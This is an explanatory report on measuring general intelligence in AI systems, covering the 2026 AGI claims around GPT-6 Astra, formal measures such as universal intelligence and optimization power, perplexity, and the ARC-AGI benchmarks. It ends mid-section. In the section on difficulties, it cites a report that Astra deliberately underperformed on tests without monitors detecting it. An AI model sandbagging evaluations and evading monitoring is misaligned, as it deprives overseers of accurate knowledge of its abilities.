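# Measuring general intelligence and capability in artificial systems

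## What is being measured

Measuring general intelligence in an artificial system means trying to find out how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. The subject was in the news in September 2026 because two executives announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived or was arriving. AGI roughly means an AI system that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks.

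On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented a new AI system, GPT-6 Astra, to reporters. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, declaring that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 8 September 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

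Huang's grounds for declaring that AGI had arrived were thin. The Free Press Journal reported in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that he cited four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models and the number of Nvidia processors used to train the latest one. TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* that this was his second such declaration of the year. As that title points out, he sells GPUs, which gives him a financial interest in the claim.

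In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that people define it differently. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. The nearest he came to a criterion was whether a system behaves as one would expect of something that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, but he gave no way to tell whether a system does. Earlier in the interview, he praised Alan Turing's 1950 paper for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with a test. When a reporter at the press briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

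The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, reviewed both statements a week after the launch. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it concluded that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The claims are therefore hard to dispute, since nobody has said what would count against them. The society also found that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

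### The thing under test

A *model* is a program trained on data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In current systems, the model is a very large neural network. One example is GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (LLM). Developers first train LLMs to predict the next word of a text.

*Agent* is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent surveyed the research for *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and found no standard definition. OpenAI applies the word to systems that carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic applies it to systems in which a language model directs its own steps and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent observe that researchers test programs that merely call a tool, programs that pursue an objective over many steps and programs that change their behaviour over time, all as "agents", though each needs a different kind of test. This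 report uses the word broadly, for anything that takes in information about its surroundings, acts on them, sees what happened and acts again in pursuit of a goal. That includes people and animals, as well as language models when software lets them act.

The *harness* is the software that feeds the model its tasks, gives it tools and memory, and carries out the actions the model selects. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and each task or question in it is an *item*.

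A benchmark score measures the model and its harness together. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments without instructions, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

### Capability and performance

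The gap between those two scores illustrates a central distinction in the subject. *Performance* is what a system did on a given occasion, while *capability* is what it can do when conditions, tools and effort are favourable. Performance can fall short of capability for mundane reasons, such as a confusing instruction, a missing tool or a time limit.

When a system solves a hard problem, this shows that it can, unless it got lucky or already had the answer. A failure is weaker evidence, because the system might still solve the problem on another attempt or in a different set-up.

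The word "favourable" makes the definition vague. A system that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, at great expense and with a person picking out the good attempt, can solve it in some sense, though probably not in the sense that a buyer or a regulator cares about. There is no natural cutoff for how favourable the conditions can be, so the clarity of a claim about capability depends on how clearly it describes them.

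### Generality, and where the term AGI came from

*Generality* is the range of tasks a system can do, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* illustrates the difference with two extremes. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could barely hold a conversation but would attempt almost anything a user could put into words.

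The term AGI originally emphasized generality. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 when discussing the implications of fully automated military production and operations. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, and he and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized it from about 2002. Most AI research at the time focused on single-purpose programs, such as those for speech recognition. The new name distinguished the people who still wanted to build a thinking machine. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, others took anyone with that ambition for "a nutcase".

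The meaning of AGI has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in the same article that many people now say AGI when they mean consciousness or superintelligence, a system far above the human level. He holds that AGI arrived with the early language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. That view is reasonable under an older definition that considers only breadth, but most people would understand Huang's announcement to mean something very different.

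OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as *all* economically valuable work, done at least as well as people do it. The difference in wording matters because a system could meet the "most" version years before the "all" version. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to the Hindustan Times in *GPT-6 Astra*. The term is usable only if writers specify whose definition they mean, such as the Charter's or Agüera y Arcas's.

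*Intelligence* also lacks a clear definition. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in 2007 that the field could not yet say in general which computational procedures it wanted to call intelligent. Roughly, people use the word for whatever enables success across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Methods of measuring intelligence differ in how they make this idea precise.

### Why one number is not enough

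Suppose two systems take the same ten-task test. System A succeeds half the time at each task. System B always succeeds at the first five and never at the other five.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on tasks 1–5 | 50% | 100% |
| Success rate on tasks 6–10 | 50% | 0% |
| Average over all ten | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks done at least 40% of the time | 10 | 5 |
| Tasks done at least 90% of the time | 0 | 5 |
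| Chance of completing a job that needs tasks 1–5 in a row | about 3% | 100% |

Systems A and B have the same average score but very different abilities. On a job that requires all of the first five tasks, B always succeeds, while A, which has a 50% chance at each task, succeeds only about once in 32 tries (assuming that success at one task does not affect the next). B always fails a job that includes any of the last five tasks, whereas A can still succeed.

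Which system is more general depends on the required reliability. At 40% reliability, A covers all ten tasks and B covers five. At 90%, A covers none and B still covers five. A statement about generality therefore needs to include the reliability level, just as a statement about capability needs to include the conditions.

Another weakness of the average is that an uneven system's score depends heavily on which tasks the test's designer chose. If the test had eight tasks of the kind that B can do and two of the kind that it cannot, B's average would be 80%. A's would still be 50%, because an even system gets about the same score on any selection of tasks.

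### Three ideas of general intelligence

The oldest formal approach defines intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many environments. This definition is associated with Marcus Hutter, who proposed a mathematical theory of a general agent in 2000. An environment is anything that gives an agent observations, responds to its actions and supplies some measure of how well it did, such as a maze, a chess game or a stock market. An agent that does well in more environments is more intelligent. The definition's great attraction is that it doesn't refer to human beings, so it applies equally to a crow, a person and a program. But somebody has to choose which environments count and how much weight each one gets, and the ten-task example shows how much such a choice can change a score. The definition also counts only success, so an agent with a stored solution for every environment would be rated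 as highly as one that worked each solution out.

Another view is that intelligence is efficiency in learning new tasks, meaning how little experience a system needs before it can do something unfamiliar. With enough data and computing power, a developer can make a system skilled at a known task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs ARC-AGI-3, describes its objective in terms of this efficiency. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says similarly in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first. The definition is hard to apply because whether a task is new depends on what the system has already encountered, and outsiders seldom know everything in a developer's training data.

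The remaining approach compares machines with people. People are the one uncontroversial example of general intelligence, so a tester can list the things people can do, measure how well they do them, and see how much of the list a machine covers. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of this kind in 2023, on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's Charter definition also takes this approach, with paid work as the list. The results are often easier to understand than those of the other approaches. But Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and there is some reason to doubt that a machine's abilities divide up the way human abilities do. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas argues that linguistic and reasoning abilities are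 harder to separate in language models.

Ranking systems by how well they do human work can give the opposite order from ranking them by how quickly they learn. A program that has absorbed a vast range of professional work but needs thousands of examples to learn anything new would rank above a bright ten-year-old on the first measure and below the child on the second. The child learns very quickly but is far from outperforming adults at most economically valuable work.

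### Two difficulties

Testers can observe only behaviour, whichever idea of intelligence they adopt. The developer of a neural network can inspect every number inside it, but nobody yet knows how to derive a general account of its abilities from those numbers. Testers therefore have to infer capability from performance, and the same performance can have several explanations. A system may answer correctly by reasoning or from memory, and it may answer wrongly because it lacks the ability, because the harness is poor, or because it is holding back. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* that Astra deliberately performed below its ability in some of OpenAI's tests without the monitoring systems detecting it. Because of this ambiguity, researchers can look at much the same results and still disagree, as they have in *Nature*, about whether current models already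 have human-level intelligence.

The other difficulty is that the systems being measured keep changing. Fried noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Old scores go out of date, and so do the test setups that produced them. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to show their models how to do things properly, and that a number of those instructions now made Astra perform worse. A harness tuned to last year's model may well understate what this year's can do. People who judge by experience instead of tests may well underestimate it too, because their experience is of the versions they have used.

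## Formal measures of intelligence and optimization

If intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many environments, a measure of it needs a list of environments and a weight for each. People who write IQ tests choose both by judgement, with human test-takers in mind, and the results don't carry over to machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on IQ tests.

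In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to remove human judgement from the choice of test environments and their weights. Their measure includes every environment a computer can simulate and weights each one by a mathematical rule.

### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and gets a reward whenever it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

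The total reward an environment can give is at most 1, which keeps scores finite even if the interaction never ends. An agent's *value* in an environment is its expected total reward there.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, since there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to write them all out. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its values V:

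$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Suppose an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Test-takers who answer 10 are applying Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average, which happens only if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

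The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can detect this way. Legg and Hutter didn't know how humans would score. They thought the human brain might be so specialized for human senses that some learning algorithms would score nearly as high.

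The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in earlier work. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is a mathematical ideal and cannot be built.

### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program for a task about lists takes a few symbols in a language designed for lists and many more in other languages. The definition of K therefore has to name a *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the programs.

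Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A is very good in the first and poor in the others, while agent B is mediocre in the first and very good in the others. The two reference machines differ only in the length of the shortest program for the first environment.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
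| Value for agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | | |
| Weights on one machine (K = 2, 3, 5) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| Weights on another machine (K = 1, 3, 5) | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.481 | 0.391 |

B is slightly more intelligent when K = 2 for the first environment, but A is clearly more intelligent when K = 1. The agents are the same in both cases, and the two machines' values of K for that environment differ by only one bit.

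Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Switching machines provably changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But adding a constant to K multiplies the weights by a constant factor, and in the example a factor of two is enough to reverse the order.

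Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. Suppose an agent's first action is "left". There is an environment in which going left first leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine has such a short program for this environment that the environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the agent scores at most 0.001, however clever its later actions, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The argument applies even to AIXI, as long as AIXI was built for a different machine.

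For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a reference machine on which that policy gets almost the highest possible score. The construction uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives no reward from the moment it deviates. An AIXI built on such a machine will follow the policy too, unless it expects very little reward from doing so, because it can find out whether deviating ends the reward only by risking all future reward. This AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

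These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be called unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to define one mathematically and failed. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate into some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone then has to choose the standard. Universal intelligence therefore still depends on a choice of which tasks matter, but that choice is harder to see because it is made by choosing the reference machine.

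### Practical tests

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, even after choosing a reference machine. Finding an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K, requires ruling out every shorter program that might generate it. Some of those programs never halt, and no general method can identify all of them. AIXI is also uncomputable.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition and a test serve different purposes. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but measuring a real system still requires an approximation.

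In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) introduced the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a practical approximation of universal intelligence. They generated random programs, treated each as an environment, and averaged an agent's reward over them. This method doesn't require calculating Kolmogorov complexity, K, because a random generator produces short programs more often than long ones, which already gives simpler environments more weight. For the reference machine, they used BF, a programming language with eight symbols in which valid programs are easy to generate at random. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and ran each remaining program with both normal and reversed rewards so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

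The tests covered a handful of learning algorithms, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds of interaction per program, the agents ranked as expected, from lowest to highest: a random agent, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI did relatively worse because it learned slowly, while the other agents kept their order. Changing details of the BF programming language made little difference.

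That is encouraging, but it is a sanity check, because Legg and Veness already had an opinion about which agents were smarter and the test's ranking matched their opinion. They acknowledged that they tried only one reference machine, and all their agents were small learning programs. Nearly 40% of the sampled environments were programs of ten symbols or fewer, and the very shortest weren't interesting. By around 30 symbols, many programs looked incomprehensible to them.

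José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a different practical test in 2010. They wanted it to work for any subject, including people, robots and extraterrestrials. They also wanted it to be "anytime", meaning that the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues later tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The people did no better than the algorithm in these environments, which had only three, six or nine states and rewards and punishments that moved in a fixed pattern.

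This result is better read as evidence that the test left out most of what people are good at than as evidence that people are no more intelligent than a lookup table with an update rule. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. The designers wanted to avoid a bias towards humans but ended up with tasks that favour lookup tables, which is the same problem as with the reference machine.

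### Should the scale be a number?

All these tests produce an ordinary number, but Samuel Alexander argues in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* that ordinary numbers may be the wrong scale. He imagines a master agent that designs other agents forever, making each significantly more intelligent than the last but deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself. This seems possible, but an ordinary numerical scale rules it out if "significantly more intelligent" means at least one point higher, because repeatedly adding a point must eventually take the designs past the master's score. The scenario is ruled out by the arithmetic of the scale, not by anything about intelligence.

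Universal intelligence avoids the contradiction because its scores never exceed 1 and the gaps between the scores of successive designs can shrink. But equal differences in score then don't mean equal differences in intelligence. Near the top of the scale, a huge improvement might change only the tenth decimal place.

Alexander's alternative uses *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2. This scale can place the designs at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master at ω.

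Alexander connects ordinals to intelligence through programs that print other programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. Someone who notices the pattern can write a loop that prints the whole series, and that loop stands for ω. Noticing further patterns leads to programs for ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and noticing the pattern among those leads to one for ω². Alexander conjectures that each new pattern takes more intelligence to notice than the last. He defines an agent's intelligence level as the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every ordinal the agent knows how to write a program for.

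In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) makes a related argument about rewards. In some tasks, no amount of one good adds up to another, as in a contest where one gold medal beats any number of silvers. If a silver is worth some positive number of points, enough silvers will outweigh a gold, however many points the gold is worth. Traditional reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, therefore can't represent such a task accurately, and Alexander concludes that it probably won't lead to AGI, by which he means an agent that has no trouble with tasks like these.

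Ordinals seem to be of little use to a tester. Alexander's agents know every logical consequence of what they know and never believe anything false. They don't act or observe anything, and just list theorems forever. Real systems make mistakes and stop after finitely many steps. A tester also compares only a finite number of systems, and ordinary numbers can represent any order among them. The useful part of the argument is the warning that a ranking can be right even though the gaps between its scores mean nothing.

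### Optimization power

Universal intelligence is a property of an agent across all environments. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure that applies to a single outcome. To calculate it, one ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share, so a smaller share means more optimization power.

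Suppose a panel has 20 switches, each of which can be on or off, giving 1,048,576 possible settings. If the agent's goal is to have all of them on and it achieves this, it has hit a target of one in 1,048,576, which is 20 bits. If it only reaches one of the best 1,024 settings, it gets 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target.

The measure is attractive because it requires no list of environments and no comparison with people. But using it requires knowing what the agent wants, which an observer has to infer from its behaviour, and a *baseline*, the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. In the example, the baseline was that all settings are equally likely. If each switch, left alone, were instead on 90% of the time, all 20 would be on about 12% of the time, and the same achievement would count as only about 3 bits. An engineer could find out which baseline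 is right for a panel of switches, but it is not obvious what would have happened "without optimization" when the achievement is winning an election or writing a novel.

Yudkowsky noticed that people choose baselines without realizing it. A person who finds a solution obvious doesn't count it as an achievement, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. He thought people said AI had made no progress partly because they measured from what was obvious to them, and the machines of 2008 were still below that level.

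#### Solved games

A commenter on the post brought up checkers, for which researchers had recently written a program that provably plays perfectly from the standard starting position. The commenter suggested that if playing well now only means following a known solution, then checkers requires no optimization power. Another commenter replied that producing the solution still takes optimization.

The formula for optimization power doesn't account for where a solution came from. A perfect game scores the same whether the player works out each move or looks it up, although the two cases differ in who deserves credit for the solution. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, which has to search for good moves in every game, while its programmers had to write it only once. The definition of intelligence as success in many environments also counts stored solutions in full. François Chollet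 later made a similar criticism of measures of skill in general.

The best possible outcome in a domain limits how many bits an agent can score there. If a domain has only two equally likely outcomes, the limit is one bit, so perfect play in a tiny game scores below mediocre play in a huge one. In fair roulette, intelligence does not help at all. Comparing agents by their bits therefore makes sense only within the same domain.

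#### Dividing by resources

Another commenter asked how optimization power differed from wealth, since rich people also achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". By this definition, an agent should achieve unlikely goals in many domains without using too many resources.

Dividing the bits by the resources used favours stopping early, because each extra bit from random search doubles the number of attempts needed. Suppose that two agents search by picking options at random and keeping the best. One tries two options and typically gets about 1 bit, while the other tries a million and gets about 20. The first gets about 25,000 times as many bits per attempt, although both use the same method. One could instead compare the number of attempts with the number that random search would have needed, but this would still require exchange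 rates between money, time, energy and prior knowledge.

Legg and Hutter rejected such ratios. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They treated efficiency as a separate and important property. That seems right for a measure of what a system can do, though a buyer who pays for every attempt will also want to know how efficient it is.

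#### A limit on measures of this kind

Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power uses only the order of an agent's preferences, and no measure of that kind can always identify the better plan. Suppose an agent ranks three equally likely outcomes as worst, middle and best. One plan guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. The guaranteed outcome is better if the agent values the middle almost as much as the best, and the gamble is better if it values the middle only slightly more than the worst. The order is the same in both cases, so any measure based only on order must rank the plans the same way in both and will be wrong in one of them. Optimization power always ranks the gamble higher, because it averages 0.79 bits, against 0.58 for the guaranteed outcome.

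Yudkowsky mentions the obvious repair, which is to use a *utility function* that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. But utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all of them doubles the agent's expected gain without changing its preferences. Comparing two agents therefore requires choosing a common unit, which their behaviour doesn't determine.

### Prediction as a general measure

The choice of reference machine is less of a problem for prediction than for AIXI. Leike and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes an ideal predictor's number of errors only by a constant. A predictor can recover from a bad starting assumption because it keeps receiving data regardless of its guesses, but AIXI may never recover because its assumptions determine which actions it tries and therefore what it observes.

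Prediction is equivalent to compression. A good compressor gives short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones, so the better it predicts a text, the smaller the file. In 1999, Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of text compression. To predict the next words of an argument, a system needs grammar, facts about the world and some grasp of its logic. When Legg and Hutter reviewed the idea in 2007, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who can guess missing letters from context, managed about 1 bit. The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, applied the idea to a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia.

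Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI. That doubt now looks much weaker, because developers have since turned text predictors into systems that write software and prove theorems. Legg and Hutter also noted that a young child knows a lot about getting around in the world, but almost none of that knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia. This point still holds, because a compression score depends on the text that the tester chooses.

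On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using prediction as an industry-wide measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published measurements of how well the company's *base models* predict text. A base model is a language model after *pretraining*, its initial training in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and before developers train it further to hold conversations or solve problems.

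The measure is *log-perplexity*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text outside its training data. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured it on its internal code, where GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.99 corresponds to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step. A recent model that scored about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain score until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

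The case for perplexity is that it doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark. Testers would learn little by giving GPT-2 a modern exam, but they can measure its perplexity on the same text they use for today's models. However, OpenAI matched capabilities to perplexity levels only after it had seen the models. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A handful of models from one company is also weak evidence that the next drop in perplexity will bring another leap in capability.

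It is also unclear how much of the avoidable error a given drop in the score removes. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but about a sixth if it were 0.30.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they train on different data and use different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and both affect the score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different labs' scores are not directly comparable. Even OpenAI's own series may not be consistent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also reports that the researcher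 Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts.

The biggest omission from a limit on perplexity alone is everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that training a model to reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Tools and a better harness don't lower it either. Mowshowitz found little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so such a limit would have missed almost all the progress OpenAI's models made in that time.

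## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a measure of intelligence that gives less credit for stored solutions. He argued that a developer can increase a program's skill at a task either by writing knowledge of the task into it or by training it on as much data as the budget allows. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

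### Skill per unit of knowledge and practice

Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The definition compares the skill a system reaches with what it used to get there. *Priors* are whatever the system already knows that helps with the task, and *experience* is the useful new information it takes in while learning. A system gets more credit when *generalization difficulty* is high, meaning that the practice examples reveal little of what it will face later. In simplified symbols:

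$$I \approx \text{average over tasks of} \;\; w \cdot S \cdot \frac{D}{P + E}$$

S is the skill reached, D the generalization difficulty, P the priors and E the experience. The weight w is how much the tester values the task.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill at the same task, so that w·S·D equals 1 for each. The first starts with a little relevant knowledge and needs a little practice (P = 0.1, E = 0.3), so it scores 2.5. The second starts with the same knowledge but needs more practice (E = 0.7), so it scores 1.25. The third needs no practice because it has the whole solution built in (P = 1, E = 0), but it has the lowest score, 1.

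The actual values of P, E and D can't be calculated because Chollet defined them by the lengths of shortest programs, so they have the same problems as universal intelligence. D, for example, is the share of a task's shortest solution that can't be obtained from the shortest program that fits the practice examples. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests that limit priors and practice and use tasks unlike anything the system has seen.

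A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. That doubt seems fair, because a judge who reasons brilliantly about hard cases but is slow to learn anything new would score poorly on Chollet's formula. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, takes a stricter view. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and rejects definitions based on economically valuable work as measures of intelligence.

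### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells by 30, and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that the largest shape turns red and the others vanish. The solver then gets a new first grid and must draw the second. Chollet allowed three tries and gave credit only if every cell was right, so the score is the share of puzzles solved.

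The puzzles limit experience by showing only a few examples and using a different rule in every puzzle. They limit priors by requiring only *core knowledge*, which people have at birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist when they move. English text would give an advantage to any person or machine that had already learned English.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The puzzles were much harder for programs. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best entry reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a neural network trains briefly on the examples of the puzzle it is solving. Large language models did poorly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.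 By about the start of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required solvers to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, taking about five minutes on each. Reported AI scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, though the 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table. Between those dates, the winners of the 2025 competition reached 24% with a small model, and Opus 4.8 reached about 72% at $2.74 per puzzle.

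ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. A developer could go further and have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A model with that much practice would hardly need to learn anything from the three or four examples in a new puzzle.

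The Gemini transcript shows that the model knew the format, but not how much of the rise from 3% to 95% came from practice. Better reasoning could account for much of it. The scores alone can't separate the effects of practice from those of better reasoning, a problem Chollet designed the test to avoid.

### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It uses small video games instead of puzzles with worked examples. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

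To keep the games varied, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are harder and work differently. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game in a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, though no individual had to solve them all.

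#### How scoring works

The score compares the number of actions a system uses with a human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle. If h is that person's count and a is the system's, then the system's score for the level is:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

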